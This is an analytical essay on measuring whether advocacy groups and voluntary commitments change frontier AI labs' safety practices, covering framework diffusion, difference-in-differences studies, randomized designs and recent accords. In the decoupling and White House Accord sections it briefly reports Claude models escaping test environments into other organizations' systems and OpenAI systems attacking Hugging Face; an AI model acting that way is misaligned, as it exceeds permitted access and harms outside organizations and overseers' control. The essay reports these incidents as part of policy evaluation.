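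METR's counts measure convergence, but they can't show where a lab got an element. Some elements, such as a plan to update the document, are so general that almost any company policy would have them. METR also has an interest in finding its own ideas widely adopted, although it prints the passages it relies on, so readers can check its classifications.

Wording is better evidence. American lobby groups write model bills for state legislators to introduce, and Jansa and Garrett (2015), in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, found that many state bills copy them closely. In a related paper, they used text-similarity scores to separate states that copied an interest group from states that copied each other. An evaluator similarly needs to separate labs that copied METR from labs that copied Anthropic. *Text as Policy* tested another method, an algorithm that finds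 similar sequences of words, on 500,000 state bills. States that reused more of each other's text also tended to have closer ties in earlier measures of diffusion.

Nobody appears to have published such a study of labs' frameworks, though it would be feasible because the documents are public and there are few of them. The evaluator would collect every version of every framework, METR's 2023 proposal, and the two example frameworks METR has written for labs. They would also collect the texts that both METR and the labs may have drawn on, such as the British government's guidance, the Seoul commitments, and a list of framework components from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They would then find the earliest document that contains each distinctive phrase. If a phrase appeared first in METR's text, then in a lab's framework, and nowhere else, that would be strong evidence that the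 lab used METR's text. If a phrase appeared first in Anthropic's framework and later in other labs' frameworks, that would suggest Anthropic was the source.

One passage shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Anthropic's threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, as METR quoted it in March 2025, concerned people with "basic STEM backgrounds". The version METR quoted in December said "basic technical backgrounds". Between those dates, OpenAI had also revised its framework, and its new threshold concerned anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". One lab may have borrowed from the other, or both may have consulted the same biosecurity specialists. The phrase is also so ordinary that the match is only weak evidence of borrowing. Twenty such matches, all first appearing in the same document, would be much stronger evidence.

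### The spread of exceptions

Labs can also weaken or abandon policies one after another. Gilardi points out that researchers can study the abandonment of policies as diffusion, just as they study adoption. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some now make their obligations depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

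One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this. OpenAI gave itself room to adjust its safeguards in response to competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so Anthropic's decision can't have prompted that change. But Anthropic had added an exception for competitors to its policy in October 2024. OpenAI could have copied that exception, or lawyers at both companies could have seen the same commercial risk.

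METR's table did not reflect OpenAI's change. In December 2025 METR still counted OpenAI among the companies with conditions for halting development, and the total had risen from seven to eight since March. The count was correct, because OpenAI's framework still contained such conditions. But a yes-or-no code can't show that a company has made its promise easier to escape. An evaluator relying on the totals would have seen the number of such pledges rise and missed that at least one was getting weaker.

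Competition probably explains the weakening of the frameworks better than their original adoption. Publishing a framework requires little sacrifice, but a lab that pauses while rivals continue could lose its position. Simmons and colleagues describe how strict regulation can survive as long as competing countries all keep it, and collapse once one of them loosens its rules. Labs also faced common pressures. Their models were approaching the thresholds at about the same time, which made the pledges harder for all of them to keep, and the American government had become less interested in regulating AI.

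Exceptions that refer to competitors can also let weaker safeguards spread automatically from one lab to others. Suppose three labs each promise a safeguard unless a rival releases a similar model without it. If the first lab breaks its promise, the second may drop the safeguard, and the third may then do the same, citing both. The second and third labs would have followed their frameworks, and someone comparing the documents would find no change.

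METR's responsibility for these exceptions depends partly on where they came from. METR's own proposal included an exception, with a duty to disclose its use. If labs took the exception from METR and left out the duty, METR supplied part of the idea, but the labs removed the part that would have discouraged them from using it. If they wrote their exceptions in response to commercial pressure, METR is much less responsible. In METR's defense, some labs might never have made a pledge without its proposal, and a weak pledge is better than none unless the pledges persuaded legislators or critics to ask for less.

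An evaluator should at least apply the same standard to credit and blame. If METR deserves credit for OpenAI's framework because METR influenced Anthropic and OpenAI came next, it also deserves blame for OpenAI's exception, since Anthropic had one first. An evaluator who wants drafts or testimony before assigning that blame should also want them before assigning the credit. By this stricter standard, METR's best claim outside Anthropic is at Google DeepMind, which names METR among the influences on its framework. But according to the institute's reviewers, that framework no longer contains an effective commitment to pause.

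## Can labs be compared with a control group?

With only twelve safety frameworks, an evaluator can't separate METR's influence from everything else that affected the labs. Researchers who study factories, polluters or listed companies have hundreds or thousands of targets, so they can use a control group. They estimate what the targets would have done without a campaign by looking at similar companies that nobody campaigned against.

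They usually do this with a method called difference-in-differences. If T is the average outcome among the targeted companies and C is the average among the others, then:

effect = (T after − T before) − (C after − C before)

Subtracting the comparison group's change removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as inflation. The two groups may start at different levels, but the result is correct only if they would have changed by the same amount without the campaign. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe what the targeted companies would have done without the campaign, so researchers look for indirect evidence, such as whether the groups followed similar trends before it began.

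### Sweatshop campaigns in Indonesia

In the 1990s, activists accused Nike, Reebok, Adidas and other brands of profiting from badly paid factory workers in Indonesia. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted regions or sectors with growth elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began. It found large real wage increases at the targeted firms.

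Two earlier publications from the same research explain the comparison in detail. The data came from a compulsory government survey of nearly all manufacturers with more than 20 employees, about 13,000 of them in 1990. Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, reported these average yearly wages for unskilled workers, in 1996 dollars:

| Plants | 1990 | 1996 | Change |
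|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters of textiles, footwear and clothing | $623 | $886 | +$263 |
| Other exporters | $824 | $905 | +$81 |
| Domestic makers of textiles, footwear and clothing | $459 | $613 | +$154 |
| Other domestic plants | $483 | $661 | +$178 |

Activists concentrated on exporters of textiles, footwear and clothing. Wages rose by $263 a year at those exporters and by $81 at other exporters, a difference-in-differences of $182 a year. Among domestic plants, clothing makers raised wages by $24 less than the others did, which is evidence against a boom across the whole clothing industry as the cause.

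The $182 could still be misleading, because the Indonesian government doubled the real minimum wage during the same years. Exporters in the targeted industries started with lower wages than other exporters and had to raise them more to comply, so their wages would have grown faster even without activists. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004) therefore controls for how far each plant's 1990 wage fell short of the 1996 minimum. Wages at foreign-owned and exporting plants in the targeted industries still grew 9 to 14 percent faster than at other plants. With further controls, including plant size and workers' education, the estimate rose to between 12 and 17 percent. Skilled workers, whose pay was already well above the minimum, got no such increase.

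Harrison and Scorse also compared plants within the targeted industries. They found that real wages at foreign-owned and exporting plants rose 20 to 25 percent more in districts where activists had concentrated their efforts than at similar plants in other districts. This comparison is more convincing than one between shoe factories and, say, chemical plants. In the 2010 article, they also reported that the campaigns lowered investment and profits and made smaller plants more likely to close, though they found no significant effect on employment.

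This is much stronger evidence than a campaigner's own account, but it measures the effect of the movement as a whole. Many groups and journalists were criticizing the same factories at once, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the wage increase. It may also leave out part of what activists achieved, which is why Harrison and Scorse describe their estimate as a lower bound. If activists helped bring about the American pressure behind the higher minimum wage, they also raised wages in the comparison group, and the formula subtracts that gain.

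The request was also fairly cheap to grant, because labor typically accounted for less than 5 percent of the price of a Nike shoe. Harrison and Scorse warn that campaigns may be less effective in industries with thinner profit margins or no famous brands. A frontier lab has a famous brand, but holding back a model could cost it far more than a wage increase cost Nike.

### Ratings and shareholder pressure

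Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied environmental ratings that guide socially responsible investors. When KLD Research and Analytics expanded the set of firms it rated, some companies received their first rating while others remained unrated, so the researchers could compare the two groups' pollution. Newly rated firms with poor ratings tended to cut emissions more than unrated firms or firms with better ratings, according to Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* KLD chose firms mainly by size, which makes it less likely that it picked firms that were about to cut pollution anyway.

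Sharkey and Bromley then asked whether a rating also affects a company's peers. They followed 252 American firms from 2000 to 2004 and compared each firm with itself over time. When the share of a firm's peers with a rating rose by one percentage point, the firm's toxic emissions were about 6.6 percent lower on average. Firms that had ratings themselves accounted for most of this difference. Unrated firms showed no significant response overall, but in heavily regulated industries their emissions were about 7 percent lower for each point. Their managers may have expected to be rated soon and cut emissions in advance.

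That result shows a risk in using unrated companies as a control group. If they also cut their emissions because of the ratings, the comparison understates the ratings' effect. Someone studying the AI Safety Index would also have few labs to use as controls, because the index already grades most of the labs worth comparing.

Shareholders can also press companies for changes, usually in private. In *Active ownership*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015) analyzed one large investor's records of such efforts, known as engagements, from 1999 to 2009. According to a summary by Karakaş (2015), also titled *Active Ownership*, the investor made 2,152 series of requests to 613 American companies, and the company made the proposed change in 18 percent of cases. This success rate was 24 percent for corporate governance requests and 13 percent for environmental and social ones. Success took almost a year and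 a half on average.

Because the investor recorded its failures, these figures provide a rare base rate for requests to companies. But the 18 percent doesn't measure the investor's influence, because some of those companies may already have been planning the change.

The study also used difference-in-differences to compare companies after successful engagements with companies after unsuccessful ones. Profitability and governance improved more in the successful group, but a company that agrees to a request may be better run, or richer, than one that refuses. Karakaş reports that success was more likely at firms with the capacity to change. This comparison therefore doesn't show whether the requests caused the changes either. That would require knowing how often similar companies made the same changes without being asked.

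### Cage-free eggs

Campaigns for cage-free eggs resemble AI safety campaigns more closely, because they produce voluntary commitments with deadlines. By May 2024, food companies had made nearly 2,600 commitments to stop using eggs from caged hens, according to a release from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal protection groups (The Baja Post, *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled*, 2024). Of these companies, 1,199 had completed the change.

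That is about 46 percent of all the commitments. The alliance's 89 percent covers only those due by the end of 2023, which is fair because a company with a 2026 deadline hadn't broken its promise in 2024. Sarfas reported in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that the rate for commitments due by the end of 2024 was 92 percent, which was still the current figure in May 2026. These rates count all companies that had complied by the time of the report, including any that did so after their deadlines. They also count a small restaurant chain the same as a large supermarket.

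The share of hens kept outside cages is a closer measure of practice. In the United States it was 45.7 percent in August 2025, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026) reports that it had reached 48 percent by May 2026, up from 10 percent a decade earlier.

Campaigners can't claim credit for all 38 points of that increase. Eleven states have banned the production or sale of eggs from caged hens, and Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* cautions that commitments may reflect European and American state laws as well as campaigns. If laws and customers would have led 40 percent of the companies with 2024 deadlines to go cage-free by the same date without a campaign, the campaigns would account for 52 of the 92 points. If 70 percent would have done so, the campaigns would account for 22. The compliance rate would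 be 92 percent in both cases, so an evaluator has to estimate separately how many companies would have gone cage-free anyway.

Comparing companies in states with and without such laws would help only partly, because a national chain may find it simpler to buy the same eggs everywhere. A law in California would then also change the eggs it buys in Texas.

### Why the method strains with nine labs

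The Future of Life Institute grades only nine companies, and a few of those are some way behind the frontier. The companies also differ in ways that make a fair comparison difficult. California's transparency law and the European rules affect some more than others. Anthropic and DeepSeek, for example, would probably have changed at different rates even if nobody had campaigned.

Campaigners also choose their targets deliberately. PauseAI UK picked Google partly because it has a base in London, which has little to do with how Google tests its models, but also because a safety report was missing. A company that has just done unusually badly will often do better next time even without a campaign.

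Suppose each of nine labs has an 80 percent chance of publishing a safety report on time whenever it releases a model. In one round of releases, eight publish on time and one doesn't, and campaigners target the one that failed. Even if the campaign has no effect, the targeted lab's expected rate in the next round is 80 percent, up from 0, while the other labs' expected rate is also 80 percent, down from 100. The expected difference-in-differences estimate of the campaign's effect would be an improvement of 100 percentage points.

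Labs also influence each other, so a campaign aimed at one lab may change others too. Suppose a campaign persuades one lab to test its models for six weeks instead of two, and the other eight partly copy it, going from two weeks to five. The formula gives an effect of one week, although the targeted lab gained four weeks and the other eight gained three each, for a total of 28.

Competition can produce the opposite error. If the other labs take advantage of the delay and each cut their testing from two weeks to one, the formula gives an effect of five weeks, although the targeted lab added only four. Total testing across the nine labs would fall by four weeks, yet an advocate could still report a large positive effect.

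### How much can nine labs prove?

An organization could avoid biased targeting by choosing at random which of nine labs to approach. Researchers could then use a permutation test to calculate how often the random draw alone would produce a result at least as favorable as the observed one if the request had no effect on any lab. That proportion is the one-sided p-value, which researchers conventionally want below 0.05.

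With one lab drawn from nine, there are nine possible draws. Even if the chosen lab improves more than all the others, the smallest possible p-value is 1/9, or about 0.11. The organization could not reach the conventional threshold however dramatic the lab's change was. With three labs, the number of possible draws is:

9! ÷ (3! × 6!) = 84

| Labs approached | Possible draws | Smallest one-sided p-value |
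|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 9 | 0.111 |
| 2 of 9 | 36 | 0.028 |
| 3 of 9 | 84 | 0.012 |
| 4 of 9 | 126 | 0.008 |

Approaching three labs therefore makes a significant result possible, but not likely. Suppose the outcome is whether a lab makes the requested change within a year. If all three chosen labs make it and none of the other six do, the p-value is 0.012. If one of the six also makes it, the p-value rises to 0.048. If two do, it rises to 0.12, so two labs copying the change would be enough to hide a real effect.

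Suppose the labs decide independently and the request raises a lab's chance of making the change from 15 to 50 percent, which would be a remarkable success for an advocacy organization. The experiment would still give a p-value below 0.05 only about 10 percent of the time, because that requires all three chosen labs to make the change and at most one of the others to do so.

Evidence with a p-value above 0.05 can still be useful. Suppose an organization approaches one randomly chosen lab, and that lab is the only one of the nine to make the change. If the request had no effect, the chance that the one lab to change would be the one approached is 1/9. If the request worked, the chance might be 80 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 7, nearly as high as for the copied wording in the earlier process-tracing example. An evaluator could combine this evidence with drafts and interviews, as long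 as the organization actually chose the lab at random.

### Designs for a handful of targets

An organization could make more comparisons by studying several practices at each lab. It would list, say, eight changes the lab has not yet made, ask for four chosen at random, and record a year later which of the eight the lab had adopted. There are 70 ways to choose four from eight, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.014 even with only one lab. Anything that affects the whole company, such as a new chief executive or a shortage of money, affects both sets of practices, so it is less likely to explain a difference between them. Harrison and Scorse used similar reasoning when they checked that skilled workers' wages had not risen along with unskilled workers' wages.

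The practices have to be similar in cost and separate enough that adopting one doesn't lead a lab to adopt another. Even then, a lab might take staff away from an unrequested safeguard to build a requested one, which would exaggerate the benefit of the request. Or the request might prompt a general review that improves all eight practices, which would hide the benefit. The organization would also have to keep quiet about four changes it wants, and few advocates would agree to that if they thought one of those changes could prevent a disaster.

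The organization would give up less by randomizing the order of its requests, because every lab would eventually get one. It could divide the nine labs at random into three groups and approach one group a year. There are 1,680 ways to form and order the groups, so if labs consistently changed only after their turn came, coincidence would be a poor explanation. The organization would need to keep its requests private for three years, which could be hard because labs' staff talk to each other. The intervals couldn't be much shorter, because the shareholder requests in Dimson and colleagues' records took a median of one year to succeed. Over three years, though, the requested change might become obsolete or a law might require it of every lab.

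A rater could randomize when it publishes its report. If it drew one month out of twelve and labs' practices improved most in that month, the p-value would be 1/12, or 0.083. Repeating the draw for a second edition would lower the smallest possible p-value to 1/144. The test needs an outcome that outsiders can measure every month, which rules out anything visible only when a lab releases a major model. Labs must also not know that the report is coming, but the Future of Life Institute's survey gave companies at least two months' warning of its 2026 grades.

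When a campaign has already taken place and nobody randomized anything, an evaluator can try a synthetic control. This is a weighted average of other labs, with the weights chosen to match the targeted lab's record before the campaign. If Y is the targeted lab's outcome, Yⱼ is the outcome at another lab j, and wⱼ is that lab's weight, the estimated effect at a later date is:

effect = Y − Σ wⱼYⱼ

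The weights are usually zero or more and add up to 1. For instance, an evaluator studying delays in Google's safety reports might find that a weighted average of OpenAI's delays (60 percent) and Meta's (40 percent) matched Google's over many earlier releases. The evaluator would then check whether Google's delays departed from that average after PauseAI UK's letter.

This requires a long run of comparable measurements, and labs have released few major models under rules similar enough to compare. It also fails for a lab that is ahead of all the others. Anthropic had the top score in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, so no weighted average of the other labs could match it. The comparison would also be spoiled if rivals copied the targeted lab. Evaluators often test the result by repeating the analysis as if each of the other labs had been the target. With nine labs, the lowest possible p-value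 is again 0.11, which occurs when the real target ranks first. Even that figure is only a rough guide unless the target was chosen at random.

An organization can also compare its results with predictions registered in advance. Suppose forecasters who don't know about a planned campaign give each of 20 changes a 15 percent chance of happening within a year, so they expect three to happen. If seven happen after the organization requests all 20, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 2 percent. Unlike a permutation test, this comparison works even if every lab receives a request.

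The comparison depends heavily on the forecasters. If they should have said 25 percent instead of 15, the probability of seven or more changes is 21 percent, and the result is unremarkable. The 2 percent figure also assumes that the changes are independent, but one new law could cause five of them. The comparison would be more credible if the forecasters had a public record of accurate predictions about labs. They would also have to be people the campaign hadn't consulted.

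No published study appears to have used any of these designs to measure an outside organization's effect on a frontier lab. The closest existing work is by The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute, which track the same promises or practices across many companies. An experiment could use their records as outcome data.

The institute would be well placed to run a randomized comparison because it already contacts all nine companies. It could write six specific recommendations, privately send each company a random three, and check a year later which of the six each company follows. That would give 27 requested and 27 unrequested practices to compare. Companies might show each other their letters, and a single decision could cover several practices, so the 54 results would provide less information than 54 independent ones. The institute would also have to keep each company's other three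 recommendations out of its public report until the year was over.

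## Do commitments and meetings change practice?

Experiments like these are rare, and in the meantime many advocacy organizations get promises. A lab signs a statement or sends an executive to a summit, and the organization that asked for it reports a success. Sociologists and economists were studying what companies do after signing such commitments long before AI labs were asked to sign them.

### Decoupling

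In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt formal rules because the people they depend on expect them to, not because the rules help them do their work. Following the rules closely could get in the way of the work, so organizations keep the two apart, which sociologists call decoupling. Organizations also avoid close inspection, because it would expose the gap.

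Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out in 2012 that an organization can also follow a policy faithfully without achieving its purpose. They thought this gap between practice and result was becoming more common. Regulators, auditors and donors increasingly check whether organizations do what they promised, but results are harder to measure, so an organization can put a lot of money and staff into procedures that have little to do with its goals.

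A lab that promises to test models before staff use them can fall short in two ways. It can skip the tests, which is a gap between policy and practice, or it can run every test and still miss the danger, which is a gap between practice and result. As an example of the second, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic was running tests, as it had promised, and some of those tests created an incident. An evaluator who checked only whether the tests took place would have rated Anthropic as fully compliant.

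### Early joiners and late joiners

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is the classic case of a voluntary commitment without penalties. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later, the American chemical industry's trade association launched the program, a set of pollution and safety codes that its members had to adopt. At first, nobody outside the industry checked whether members complied.

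In a 2000 article, Andrew King and Michael Lenox used records of toxic emissions from about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996 to compare members with nonmembers. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the program began, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox concluded that it is difficult for an industry to regulate itself without explicit sanctions.

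This result means that an evaluator can't treat a signature as a sign of progress, since the companies with the worst records may have the most to gain from signing. It doesn't prove that joining made firms worse. Members differed from nonmembers to begin with, and a heavily polluting firm might have improved slowly whether or not it signed.

Whether a company acts on a voluntary commitment can depend on when it signed. In 2010, Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho studied Climate Challenge, a program from 1995 to 2000 in which American electric utilities made voluntary agreements with the Department of Energy to limit greenhouse gases. They found that participants as a whole did not cut emissions significantly more than other utilities. Utilities that joined early tended to make real reductions, but late joiners mostly got the good publicity without doing much.

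An average over all signers can therefore hide a real change. If 4 early signers each cut emissions by 20 percent and 12 late signers cut nothing (invented figures), the average cut is 5 percent. However, Delmas and Montes-Sancho also found that early signers had faced more political pressure from their states and had closer ties to the trade association. Because of that pressure, they might have made some of their cuts without the program.

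### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

AI companies made their first major commitments to a government in July 2023, when seven of them signed eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to do the following:

1. Test models for dangers, using both their own staff and outsiders.
2. Share information about risks with governments and each other.
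3. Protect unreleased model weights.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognize AI-generated sound and images.
6. Report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail.
7. Do research on risks to society.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the commitments, and searched for evidence in what each company had published by December 31, 2024. They did not use leaks or news reports. Two team members independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

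The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13 percent). Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which was scored on three indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each, two other companies met one each, and the remaining 11 met none. Together, the 16 companies scored 8 of a possible 48 points, or 17 percent.

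Some of the indicators were much easier to satisfy than others:

| Indicator | Companies credited | Reason for credit |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 | Companies have a commercial reason to advertise this |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 | All had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body |
| Shares information with the government | 2 | OpenAI and Anthropic had given the institute access to their models |
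| Tests for all the risks the commitment names | 2 | OpenAI and Anthropic had covered the full list |
| Has a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 | Anthropic had mentioned one in its security standard |
| Helps citizens understand AI | 0 | None |

As with the electric utilities, the early signers did better. The July 2023 group averaged 69.0 percent and the September 2023 group 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the promises fit the early signers' business better. They also considered whether the July group did better because it had longer to publish its documents, but both groups had more than 15 months.

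The individual scores support this explanation. Six of the seven July signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, and they had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the September group's average. Signing early therefore doesn't seem to have helped a company that wasn't a large developer, though one company is very little evidence.

### Why a score isn't an effect

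A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence from the company, not that the company did nothing. Only the sixth promise was about public reporting, so a company could keep the others without publishing anything about them. Companies also have a decent reason to keep quiet about security, because a full description of how they guard their weights could help a thief. But some companies did publish something, which shows that partial disclosure is possible.

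Points can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people recognize AI-generated sound and images, but many of them make no models that produce either, so they met the promise automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms makes child sexual exploitation harder to detect. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps in the right direction, even if a company also did things that worked against the promise.

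More important for an evaluator, the scores describe what companies had done by the end of 2024, and there are no comparable scores from before they signed. OpenAI had already published a report on GPT-4's risks, including results of tests by outside experts, four months before it signed. As with the cage-free egg pledges, the same score could reflect a small effect or a large one. OpenAI met 25 indicators, for a score of 83 percent. If it would have met 20 of them without the commitments, the commitments added 17 percentage points, but if it would have met only 5, they added 67.

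Wang and colleagues supplemented their own reading by asking an AI search tool what each company had done since the beginning of 2023. That is more than six months before the first companies signed and a year and a half before Apple did, so the results could include things that companies did before signing. Including those actions is reasonable for checking whether a company's conduct matches its promise, but the search can't show that the promise caused the conduct, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that it does. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they changed because of it.

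A researcher could still construct a baseline by using archived web pages to score the same 30 indicators as of July 2023, and could also score a few developers that never signed. Comparing the two groups' changes would be a difference-in-differences study like the one on Indonesian factories, though it would mostly measure disclosure.

The evidence is also two years old. Anthropic has since activated its ASL-3 security measures, so it has probably done more to keep its third promise than its 2024 score reflects, though outsiders still can't judge how much. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies' promises remained in place. The companies had said they would keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force, and laws in California and Europe now cover some of those issues.

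### Four tests

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies signing them, and verifiable by the public. The lack of a baseline and the history of Responsible Care suggest two further questions, about cost and existing plans. An evaluator could put any commitment through four tests.

**Is it specific?** Two people with the same evidence should be able to agree whether the company kept its promise. Wang's two scorers disagreed at first on 117 of their 480 judgments, largely because the commitments were vaguely worded. One promise was to empower "trust and safety teams", and the scorers had to decide for themselves what would count.

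**Does keeping it require a sacrifice?** The company should have to give up something it values to keep the promise, such as money, secrecy or a launch date. Otherwise the promise is easy to keep, and keeping it is weak evidence about the company. It also helps if breaking the promise would hurt the company.

A company's promise to do what it already does or plans to do changes its practice only if the promise prevents a later reversal. The best evidence of existing plans is budgets, drafts and public statements from before the company signed.

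Someone outside the company should be able to check whether it kept its promise, or find out from an inspector who is free to report bad news.

Passing all four tests doesn't prove that a commitment changed anything, but if a commitment fails them, an evaluator probably can't show that it did. Companies have good reason to avoid commitments that pass, so an organization that counts signatures will tend to collect weak commitments. Two agreements from the autumn of 2026 are recent enough that an evaluator can apply the tests before knowing the agreements' outcomes.

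### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes it as a two-page document, one page of which is signatures. The accord sets out four layers of control over frontier models. First, a company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator should check them as well. Fourth, an independent board committee should oversee all of this and see that the company fixes any problems.

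The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and nobody announced a way to enforce it. It also had no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, which came on December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. The table adds what the signers were already doing and what outsiders could check. The White House's statement names SpaceX instead of xAI, which was part of SpaceX by December.

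| Promise | Deadline | What signers already did | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group, which its leadership can override | That the team exists, but hardly its authority |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since March; OpenAI signed up four assessors in November | The auditor's name, and its findings if it may publish them |
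| Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 | Anthropic had published a safety roadmap | The roadmap, and later whether the company kept to it |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | All six had published safety frameworks | The standards, if the company releases them |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | January 31, 2027 | The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could halt a release | Probably that the committee exists, but not what it discussed |

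The deadlines make the accord more specific than most such promises. But a company only has to hire its auditor by December 31, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The last promise is only an aim. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding, but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

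Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise by letting experts examine everything, or by paying a firm to review a short list of controls that the same firm had helped design. Desai's company sells audits of this kind and could gain customers from stricter requirements, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord's two pages.

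The auditor promise probably adds little for Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI reached its agreements with assessors seven weeks after signing the accord, which may have sped them up, but pressure had also been building since OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face. xAI, Meta and Nvidia are better places to look for a change. xAI did poorly on risk assessment in the AI Safety Index, so outside examination of its controls by mid-2027 would be new, as far as the public record shows.

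An evaluator should write down now what would count as a change in practice by the middle of 2027. Reasonable candidates are:

- An auditor confirms that it examined working controls at a company where no outsider had done so before.
- An auditor reports that a control failed, and later confirms that the company fixed it.
- A company delays or restricts a model because of what an auditor or the board committee found.
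- A company's new standards require something that its safety framework did not, and an outsider sees the company doing it.

Six press releases naming six auditors on December 31 would show only that the companies had met a deadline.

Even a real change would have several possible causes. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic warned investors about unpredictable legal claims. A company in that position might hire an auditor to protect itself in court. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force has also put pressure on labs outside the accord, telling them in October to report incidents. To claim credit for a new audit, an advocacy organization would have to show that it influenced the accord and that the accord led to the audit.

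### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited leading people in AI to Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland, to ask whether they could agree on common principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings leaders together for private discussions, followed the meeting with a series of confidential talks and published the ten Dumfries House Principles on December 4. The King gave a reception at Buckingham Palace for the contributors.

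The Dumfries House Principles are very general. Under the principles, according to *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (ABC News, 2026), AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", humans must always control it, and it must serve humanity and the environment. The principles also mention "potential existential risks". *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) adds prudence at the frontier, human accountability, and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. It says the principles are meant to express values against which people can judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation.

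It isn't clear that any company made a promise. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper New Statesman, also reports that companies agreed to the principles. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, however, describes participants from these companies who contributed to the text, and quotes George Osborne of OpenAI saying "We welcome" the principles. Welcoming a principle is much weaker than promising to follow it, so an evaluator should find out which the companies did before coding any of them as "promised".

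Most labs would say that they already try to make their models safe and keep humans in control, so the principles add nothing visible to their plans. Outsiders can't check whether labs follow the principles, because no particular act would break them. The announcement doesn't require a company to spend money, delay a model or publish anything. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers must turn the principles into practice. That missing step would involve making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to retirement.

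A defender of the meetings would say that the contacts matter more than the text. The King said he hoped the relationships and conversations would continue and lead to "more rapid and practical implementation". Contacts can change practice. If the heads of security at two labs meet at a palace and later warn each other about an attack, the meeting will have changed what the labs do, even though none of the principles mentions such warnings.

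But people who run AI companies meet often. James Arroyo, the foundation's director, said the gathering would not have been possible without the King. That may well be true of the whole group, which included academics, officials and charities. The claim is less convincing for contact between the labs, because executives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia were together at the White House later that month. If the meetings had an effect of their own, it was more likely between people from different fields.

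The foundation could find out by surveying participants soon after the reception and again six months later. It could ask whom they had met for the first time, whether they would have met that person anyway, whether they had been in touch since, and what came of it. The talks were confidential, so the foundation is probably the only one that could do this without leaking participants' names. Because it would be evaluating its own work, it would need to report how many contacts led to nothing.

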